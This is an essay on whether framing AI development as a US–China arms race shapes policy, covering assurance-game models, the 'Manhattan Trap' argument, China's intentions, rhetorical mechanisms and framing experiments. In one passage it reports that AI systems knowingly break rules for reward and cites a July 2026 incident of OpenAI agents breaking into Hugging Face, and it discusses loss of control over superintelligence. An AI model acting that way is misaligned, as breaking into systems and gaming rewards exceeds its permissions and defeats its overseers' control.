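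In this model, a framing would influence decisions through enmity. Politicians who persuade their country that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a shared catastrophe push e towards 1, and higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster in the model. But a laggard whose technology has little chance of working will wait, however much it fears losing. Expectations about the other side matter most in a middle range, where the states are again in an assurance game and each refrains from the riskier versions only if it expects the other to do the same. Outside this range, the technology and the stakes mostly determine what the states do.

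In the model, states may also speed up for reasons unrelated to how anyone talks about the rival. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, they can both refrain from using it until they have mastered it. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then deploy. An observer might blame the race framing for this sudden rush when the safety improvement had caused it.

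All these results assume that a shared disaster is worse than losing. During the Cold War, some people thought the opposite, as in the slogan "better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning about AI could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The model also assumes that each state can see exactly how much the other knows, which rules out the kind of misjudgement that helped to drive the Manhattan Project.

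### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons against it.

They start with two premises that the case for racing needs. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these premises. They argue that anyone who accepts them should expect three dangers:

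- War: if superintelligence would cancel out nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- Loss of control: a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, and that leaves little time to learn how to control the result.
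- Concentration of power: the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Given these dangers, they say, superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or assurance game. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both restrain, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. (The printed table seems to swap the payoffs for racing alone and restraining alone.) The formula above gives a threshold of 8/9, so a state should hold back unless it is almost 90 percent sure that its rival is racing. Even fairly unreliable inspections would therefore be enough.

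But another example in the same paper favors going ahead. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. It would hold back if the chance of losing control were 30 percent instead of 10. With the original numbers, restraint is better only if China's chance of going ahead is below 10 percent. That threshold was 89 percent in the other example, and no one has measured the quantities needed to determine which is closer to the truth.

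Supporters of the dominance doctrine would dispute this number because, as Amadori and colleagues point out, the doctrine depends on the belief that those who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes a loss of control likelier, but they take no position on how likely it is. Later evidence has made the worry more concrete. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite investigations of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This evidence shows that control has failed in systems well short of superintelligence, but it doesn't establish how likely control of a superintelligence is to fail.

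The danger of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a state this complacent would have no reason to race either. That reply is logically sound, but real governments may be partly informed, and so worried enough to fund their own project but not to bomb a rival's. Rendall and colleagues do think the risk of war would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

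The assumption about motives may be the weakest part of the argument. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, not only for safety, could prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma after all. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman cite, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which goes further than mutual restraint. Concentrated power at home endangers citizens, but a leader who expects to control the system might see it as a benefit.

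Katzke and Futerman's argument is also narrower than the policy debate, because it concerns a race to superintelligence. They say that the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, and that this need not involve such a race. Even if their argument is right, it gives little guidance on whether to sell H200 chips or pass a state law on testing. The distinction also matters for verification. They think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, but they consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case inspectors could no longer rely on the size of the data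 centres.

### What China is trying to build

China's intentions don't matter if the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, but they matter more than anything else if it is an assurance game. The evidence about those intentions is mixed.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not think China is obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to get there first, or that secrecy and controls on technology have reached the level of the nuclear arms race yet. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018 and now writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they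 lobby and may gain from exaggerating the threat.

Companies that profit from fear of China could still be right about China. China's limited secrecy is better evidence than their motive, because a government that expected a decisive advantage from superintelligence would have good reason to stop its companies from publishing their work. Such a government would not have wanted DeepSeek to release R1 in January 2025. The release isn't conclusive, though, since a government can be slow to see what its companies are doing, and a company that is behind may publish to win users.

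Those who think China is racing can point to its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its heavy state investment in domestic chips, and some newer evidence about superintelligence itself. Amadori and colleagues list Meta and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cite a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that artificial general intelligence is now the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues cite, as a contrast to their own view, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

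Most of this evidence concerns something other than a race to superintelligence. The 2017 plan aims at leadership in AI, which fits a competition for markets and growth at least as well. A country that cannot rely on buying American chips would invest in its own whether or not it was racing. Alibaba's aim is a company's aim and doesn't show that the Chinese state is directing a national effort. But the same standard has to apply to the United States, where companies also build most of the AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls, including those on the H200, suggests that it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays urged the United States to stay ahead, wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for the race.

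The timing of the newer statements is ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, and Chinese talk of superintelligence did become noticeable after several years of American talk about it. This could be the early stage of a self-fulfilling race, or Chinese developers could have ignored the Americans and reached the point where the goal seemed achievable. Internal Chinese documents that cited American speeches as a reason to speed up would help to decide between these explanations. Public diplomacy would not, because a state can agree to talks, as China did in 2026, and still race.

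China is clearly competing with the United States in AI, but it is much less clear that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. A reasonable official could put the probability that it is at 0.15 or at 0.4. With the payoffs in the assurance game above, restraint is the better choice at 0.15 and racing is better at 0.4. A framing that moved an official from one estimate to the other could therefore reverse the decision without contradicting any known fact.

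## How a framing can narrow the choices of those who govern

A framing can affect a decision without changing what anyone expects China to do. It may keep some options from reaching a committee, or lead members to give up an option they still prefer because they can't defend it in public. Scholars have described several such mechanisms, and each should leave different traces in drafts, memos, minutes and votes.

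### Options that nobody drafts

Officials usually choose from a short list of options that someone else has written. A framing influences the list because staff look for solutions to the problem it defines. If that problem is how to keep America ahead of China in AI, staff probably won't propose a treaty that limits both countries, so it gets left off the list without anyone having to argue against it.

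It is hard to prove that a framing kept an option from being considered, since most possible options go undrafted because nobody wants them. A missing option is evidence only if people with access to the process wanted it. The best evidence would be an option that appears in an early memo and disappears after someone redefines the task. It would also help to find an agency that had similar interests, did not use the framing, and drafted the option.

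Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values by building it. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that he ruled out laws that would slow AI down because he believed its development was inevitable.

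Blumenthal may have been predicting, correctly, that a pause had too little support. He cited competition between companies, not with China, so his remark is weak evidence about the arms race framing in particular. The option wasn't hidden from him either, since two of the subcommittee's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley also published a plan for an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Even if a belief in inevitability led him to rule out a pause, he was still willing to propose fairly strict regulation.

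Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue more broadly that popular accounts of AI risk narrow the range of policies governments consider. They compare one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy or disempower humanity unless governments can shut down its development. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to an abundant future. The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless the affected communities gain power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each text describes the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes, which makes other remedies look pointless.

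Oldenburg and Papyshev then point to similar assumptions in government policy. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the computing power needed to train a model to decide whether its rules applied, which they read as a belief that more computing means more danger. But officials might also choose such a threshold because computing power is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and they leave that question to future interviews. So they have found that the texts and policies resemble each other, but they have not yet shown that the ideas constrain anyone.

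They report an earlier finding that counts against a strong version of the claim. Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but planned for it differently. Believing that AI is inevitable evidently still leaves a government with many choices.

### Reasoning from Korea and Munich

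Officials also narrow their choices when they decide that a new situation is like an old one. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied this in the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large ground forces to the South. He focused on three comparisons officials made: to Korea, where the United States had intervened in 1950 to stop a communist invasion; to Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler's demands in 1938; and to Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954.

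Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think through decisions as well as to justify them. An analogy helps them define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response. It also suggests whether each option will work, whether it is right and what might go wrong. The Korean analogy suggested that North Vietnam was an outside aggressor and that American force could stop it. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American troops approached its border.

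The warning matters to the causal argument because a general wish to contain communism could have justified either a gradual campaign or an all-out one. Fear of provoking China again helps explain why Lyndon Johnson chose the gradual one. If an analogy explains details of a decision that the government's broader aims leave open, it is harder to dismiss as mere rhetoric.

Khong found that officials used historical analogies in private debates over Vietnam as well as in speeches. He used interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents to test the sceptics' view that leaders decide first and then look for a parallel to sell the decision. If the sceptics were right, the analogies should appear mainly in speeches. At a White House meeting in July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, likened hesitation over Vietnam to Munich. George Ball, the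 under secretary of state, had written a long secret memo in October 1964 that explained, among other things, why South Vietnam was not Korea. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a memo disputing the comparison with the French defeat. Officials would hardly have disputed the analogies in secret if nobody around the president took them seriously.

Even in private meetings, an adviser who wants the president to fight has a reason to mention Munich, whether or not it shaped his own view. It is also harder to explain why officials preferred the Korean comparison to Dien Bien Phu. If they did so because they already wanted to intervene, the comparison was an excuse even in private. Khong draws on cognitive psychology to argue that people reach for events that come easily to mind and look similar on the surface, and then stick with them. Dean Rusk, Johnson's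 secretary of state, had worked on Korea as a senior diplomat in 1950. This could explain the preference for Korea even if officials had not already decided to fight, but it doesn't rule out that they had. An official who changed his mind about Vietnam after losing faith in the analogy would be better evidence that it shaped decisions.

The same test applies to analogies in AI policy. A government that really reasoned from the Manhattan Project would copy features that the new situation doesn't obviously require, such as secrecy or a single state-run laboratory, even though private companies already build the leading systems. Minutes showing that officials settled such details by asking what their predecessors did in 1942 would be strong evidence of this reasoning, unlike a speech that calls for a new Manhattan Project.

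### Complying without agreeing

At least some of Khong's officials believe their analogies. In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, Krebs and Jackson (2007) explain how rhetoric can work without belief. They consider persuasion a problematic explanation, both theoretically and methodologically, and propose coercion instead. In their model, a speaker and an opponent argue before a public whose judgement matters to both. The speaker succeeds by leaving the opponent without a reply that this public would accept. The opponent then goes along with the demand, regardless of private belief.

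Suppose 60 of 100 legislators privately favour a bill requiring safety tests for AI. For each of them, voting for it is worth 3 on some scale. A colleague then says that anyone who supports the bill is helping China win. A supporter who can't answer the charge to the voters' satisfaction loses 5. If r is the probability that voters accept the supporter's reply, then:

expected cost of a yes vote = 5(1 − r)

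The cost is below 3 as long as r is above 0.4. At r = 0.6 the cost is 2, and the bill passes by 60 votes to 40. At r = 0.2 the cost is 4, and the bill gets no votes because all 60 supporters abandon it, even though nobody has changed their mind about safety tests or China. In a real legislature some members would care more about the bill than others, so only some would switch, but ten defections would be enough to defeat it.

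The numbers are invented, but the hearings that Leach studied contain an accusation of this type. Rijul Gupta, head of the AI company DeepMedia, contrasted a state-driven Chinese approach with a market-driven American one, and warned senators against adopting "regulations that China has put in place". A senator who wants a new regulator now has to explain why the idea isn't Chinese, which is quite easy because Americans already accept federal regulators for drugs and aircraft. A senator who thought the United States should accept parity with China in AI would find that position much harder to defend.

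People can resist this kind of pressure when they have a reply to it. McCormick could defend the sale of Nvidia's chips as a way to stay ahead, and Meeks could attack it as a way to fall behind, so neither had to stay silent because of the race framing.

Rhetorical coercion should show up in the record as a difference between what people say privately and what they do in public, as it does for Johnson. In recorded telephone calls on a single day in May 1964, he told Bundy that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for but saw no way to get out, and he suggested to Senator Richard Russell that Congress would impeach a president who withdrew. These calls complicate Khong's account. Johnson also told Bundy that he feared another Korea, so the analogy was on his mind, but fear that the public would not accept withdrawal may have done more to keep him in the war.

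A gap of this kind isn't proof by itself, because a legislator may also vote against his own judgement to keep a company's donations. The two explanations differ in what should happen when the audience changes. A legislator who fears voters should support the bill in an unrecorded vote or after announcing his retirement. One who needs the donations may still oppose it in an unrecorded vote, because the company's lobbyists may find out how he voted.

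### Threats to survival

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. A speaker tells an audience that something it values, usually the nation, may not survive, and asks for a measure that normal politics would not allow. The theory calls this attempt a securitizing move. It succeeds if the audience accepts the claim, even if the danger is imaginary.

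The record of a successful securitization should therefore contain a claim about survival, signs that the audience accepted it, and a departure from normal procedure, such as emergency powers, secrecy or a skipped vote. Talk of war is not enough on its own. Mast compared chips to missiles, but the export bill in his committee went through an ordinary vote. A congressional advisory body made a securitizing move in 2024 when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, and the success of that move depended on Congress.

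Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that many AI policies need no securitization. Their example is Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, a requirement they compare to normal practice in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They think the government would probably need securitization to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. But Biden's reporting rule was not entirely ordinary, because he imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Without this national security law, he would have had to seek the authority from Congress.

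Securitization also does not determine which exceptional measure a government takes. A government that fears AI-designed biological weapons may restrict its own developers, for example by making them limit what their models can do in biology, while one that fears defeat by China may help its developers go faster. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that measures against a rival can protect everyone. If Washington made companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

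### What 25 texts can show about causes

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells base their argument on 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes and used the results to distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat language names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action. Risk language describes harms that might occur and calls for precaution and regulation. The table shows how many times pairs of codes occurred together.

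| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

Regulation occurred more often with the code "risk", and militarization with "adversary", even after adjusting for how much more common "risk" was (1,135 uses to 255). Regulation occurred with about 6 percent of the uses of "risk" and 0.4 percent of the uses of "adversary". For militarization, the rates were 2 percent and 7 percent.

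The contrast is clearest between Biden's order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times. Regulation accounted for 20 percent of all the codes in the order but only 3 percent in the report, while militarization accounted for under 2 percent in the order and 11 percent in the report.

Threat language can accompany military responses without causing them. Congress created the commission to study national security, and that mandate would explain both its interest in China and its interest in weapons. The type of document also matters, since an order that issues rules will mention regulation whatever its drafters think of China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions' mandates. They also consider whether the Trump administration preferred threat language and the Biden administration risk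 language, but find too few examples to decide.

The choice of texts also limits the findings. The researchers searched government websites for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the sample can't show how often the government treats AI as a security issue overall. Most of the texts also record what speakers said, but securitization depends on whether an audience accepted it.

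Discourse analysis can establish who used a description, when they began and which measures they linked to it. This can be enough to refute a causal claim. If nobody in a government spoke of an adversary until a month after it had settled on a policy, that talk did not produce the policy. Showing that a framing did produce a policy requires a randomized experiment or detailed evidence about the individual decision.

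### One slogan for several aims

A vague framing can also make a decision easier to reach. Suppose that in a 100-seat legislature, 25 members want to subsidise chip factories for military reasons, 18 for the jobs and 12 to reduce imports. None of these groups can pass a bill alone, but all 55 members can vote for one to "win the AI race" without agreeing on what winning means.

A different group was able to unite in 2023 because its statement was vague. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but proposed no policy in it. Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were among those who signed it. A year later, California considered a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, which Bengio supported and OpenAI opposed.

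If a vague framing holds a coalition together, its members should give different reasons for the same vote, and the coalition should weaken as the text becomes specific. Drafters who know this will keep the statement of purpose broad. Companies can join the coalition for commercial reasons, which is one way lobbyists use the race framing.

The framing might supply the last few votes a bill needs to pass. But it would have forced that result only if nothing else could have won the same votes, and politicians are good at finding other slogans. The 55 members in the example might have voted just as readily for "American jobs and security".

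### When a framing can force a decision

Problem definition and rhetorical coercion are the mechanisms most able to force a decision, because each can rule out an option entirely. Officials still have to choose among the options that remain.

The way a problem is defined can narrow the choices of those who govern if a small group controls the list of options, outsiders can't add to it, and the missing option would probably have won. A secret programme run by a few officials may meet the first two conditions. Congress meets them less often because any member can introduce a bill, although committee leaders can deny it a hearing. The third condition is the hardest to establish because an option that nobody drafted has no supporters to count.

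Rhetorical coercion occurs only when policymakers depend on an audience that already accepts the framing, have no reply that audience would tolerate, and would probably have chosen differently without the pressure. The case of chip exports doesn't meet these conditions because McCormick had such a reply. The case of an agreement with China to limit the most capable systems might meet them, if enough members of Congress privately wanted one but none thought they could defend it to their voters. Even then, the conditions may not last, because a serious accident could make caution acceptable within days.

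The other mechanisms mostly shape decisions rather than force them. Officials who dislike one analogy can usually find another, as Ball did with Dien Bien Phu, so an analogy is likely to force a choice only when everyone with influence accepts the same one. Securitization comes closest to forcing a decision when the law lets the government act only if there is a threat to national security. A president who can't get a bill through Congress may then be able to proceed only if the issue counts as defence.

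One of the two stronger mechanisms can also lead to the other. Once officials learn that they can't defend an option in public, they have little reason to keep drafting it, and newcomers may never hear of it. Ten years later, the files would contain no objections or signs of pressure, so officials would appear to have agreed. The evidence of coercion would be in files from around the time the option last appeared.

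## What experiments show about framing and policy preferences

Researchers can't observe the same legislature making a decision both with and without talk of a race, so they compare groups of people instead. They randomly assign people to read different descriptions, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including their politics and their view of China. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference. Random assignment also prevents people from picking the framing that suits a choice they have already made.

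The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same.

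Because Tversky and Kahneman assigned the wording at random, the formula for the probability of necessity gives a lower bound of (0.72 − 0.22) / 0.72 = 0.69. At least 69 percent of the people who chose the certain programme after reading about lives saved would have gambled if they had read about deaths instead. A change of wording can therefore be decisive for most of the people who make a particular choice.

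In the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman reworded identical options, so anyone who switched was responding to the words alone. Researchers call this equivalency framing. A politician who talks about a race uses emphasis framing, which stresses some considerations, such as China's spending, and leaves out others, such as accidents. A listener who changes her mind may be responding sensibly to something she had overlooked, or to a fact she didn't know. Experiments on emphasis framing therefore often measure a mixture of framing and information, and their results can't be predicted from the size of the effect in the disease problem.

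### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested messages about a US–China arms race on 2,000 Americans. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the two countries were spending billions of dollars on AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups also read one message:

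- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks message warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not understand or control, which could lead to a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
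- The common-humanity message contained the same warning, word for word, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could serve the good of the world if people managed it properly.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The figures in the table are sums of the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, which reproduces the questionnaire. The remaining respondents were neutral, didn't know or gave no answer.

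| Group | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The messages changed very little. The one clear effect was that people who read the war-risks message were less supportive of military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, puts the drop at 27 percent. This can't mean percentage points, since the share who agreed fell by only about three points. It probably refers to the average score, which fell from about 0.62 to 0.43 among people with an opinion, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The drop is large as a percentage because the starting average was low, but it is only about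 a fifth of a point on the scale.

Even this effect may not be real. The war-risks and common-humanity messages gave the same warning about accidents, yet only the war-risks message reduced support for military investment. The quotations might explain the difference, because Musk's blamed competition between nations, while Hawking's was about AI in general. Chance might also explain it. Testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

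Respondents also didn't treat military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who warns the public about an arms race has to explain that one policy may undermine the other. They add that people who read the war-risks message were more likely to see the two as incompatible, but the evidence for this is weak. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 for that group and −0.06 for the control group, and with about 500 people in each, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

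All four groups, including the control group, first read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different arguments about a race rather than measuring the effect of the race framing itself. The nationalist message's failure to raise support for military spending therefore doesn't show that the framing has no effect. If the opening sentence raised support for military AI by 20 points in every group, comparing the groups would not reveal it. Measuring the framing's effect would have required a fifth group that read about American and Chinese investment in AI without any mention of an arms race.

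The average for the nationalist group could also hide opposite reactions. Agreement with military investment fell by one point and disagreement rose by three. The message may have had no effect, or it may have alarmed some readers into supporting the investment and turned slightly more of them against it.

### Experiments on related messages

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled technology. So emphasis framing can change what people want the government to do about AI, at least right after they read a one-sided message. This makes it plausible that talk of a race could do the same, but messages about China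 may evoke very different feelings from messages about the environment.

Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, examines a case closer to the rivalry. His doctoral research included a survey experiment in Taiwan, whose dominance in chip manufacturing many people see as protection against Chinese attack. He concludes that people become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with them in technology. Taiwanese respondents live under a real military threat, however, so a reminder of the competition may affect them because of that danger. An American who reads that China is ahead in AI has much less at stake and may not react the same way.

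*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an informal test, asked 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. About half of them first imagined a crisis in which they were the American president and heard that China had made a breakthrough in AI. The scenario may have raised their estimates. If it did, the result would matter because in an assurance game, a leader who thinks the rival is more likely to cooperate has more reason to hold back. But with about 20 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only a very large effect. The respondents were also not typical, since AI risk is a staple topic on LessWrong.

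Warnings about danger may not always increase support for restraint, either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is only a correlation, and people who follow the technology closely might see both its risks and its military value. If so, telling someone about the risks would not make them want AI weapons. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely too heavily on the war-risks result.

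### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Opinion polls show the attitudes a framing can appeal to, but they do not test its effect. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of the 2,000 Americans surveyed that spring rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. The same share, 72 percent, rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win.

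That conclusion goes further than the answers support. RAND did not ask respondents what they would give up for leadership, and most people will call a good thing important if they don't have to give up anything for it. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. For some respondents, then, leadership may have meant having a share in a promising technology rather than beating a rival.

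Other polling suggests less enthusiasm. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Among all adults, 43 percent called it extremely or very important and 22 percent not too or not at all important. The two surveys used different scales, so they don't show that support fell after 2025. Pew also found that Americans were three times as likely to think China was ahead in AI as to think the United States was. If believing that China is winning were enough to make people put speed first, few people should support rules that slow companies down.

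When the polling firm Change Research asked voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China, a majority chose the rules (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, found that Americans want the country to advance in AI and also want to keep safety rules. Similarly, Zhang and Dafoe's experiment found almost no correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation.

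To find out which parts of a policy people care about, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each proposal combined, at random, a priority (safety or innovation), a regulator (government or companies) and a level (national or international). Respondents picked proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features, and it was much the same for AI in warfare as for AI at work. It was relatively large in the United States. Respondents in China also picked safety-first proposals more often, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

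This experiment did not vary race language, so it cannot show how easily an argument about China would change the preference for safety. If the race framing is behind Washington's preference for innovation, though, the results make it unlikely that the framing worked by persuading most voters to want the same thing. Voters may still let politicians do as they like on AI because they care more about other issues.

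### Getting a legislator's attention

Officials are harder to experiment on than citizens, but in late 2021 two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only background about the think tank, and whether it stressed technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. One story, according to their own summary, was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

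The researchers measured engagement by counting how often people in each office clicked on links, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Engagement was 28 percent higher with expert information than with the control email, and 34 percent higher with a story. These increases are relative, so a 34 percent rise from a response rate of 10 percent would bring it to 13.4 percent. In both parties, legislators engaged equally with the competitive and ethical framings.

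So the race framing got no more attention than the ethics framing, at least from state legislators a year before ChatGPT. Because the experiment compared the two framings with each other, it provides little evidence of how either would do against no framing. It is also better evidence about which subjects reach legislators than about what they decide. A click takes almost no effort and may come from an assistant, and somebody who opens a fact sheet about China could go on to support a safety bill or oppose it.

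Members of Congress may not get the race framing from the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. In weeks when the public posted one standard deviation more about AI than usual, Congress posted about 22 percent more. For messages about geopolitical competition, the increase was under 4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. He found the same pattern when he used *New York Times* coverage instead of public messages. Yet over the same three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that were about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter.

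Schiff suggests that on geopolitical questions members of Congress may listen only to military and foreign policy experts. He also warns against interpreting his results as causal, because some outside event could have prompted the public and Congress to post in the same week. Members of Congress posted on average less than one message a week about AI and competition, so the method could have missed a moderate influence. But if Schiff's suggestion is right, experiments on ordinary citizens study people who did little to bring the framing into Congress.

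### From a survey answer to a vote

Respondents in these surveys read a few sentences and answer within minutes, while a member of Congress has heard about the race for years from colleagues, donors and intelligence officials. Repetition could make the framing's effect much larger than a survey can produce. It could also mean that the framing has already had its effect, so one more speech changes nothing. Earlier exposure is a growing problem for new experiments too, because a control group in 2026 has probably met the idea of an AI race many times before the survey, even if the phrase isn't in the questionnaire.

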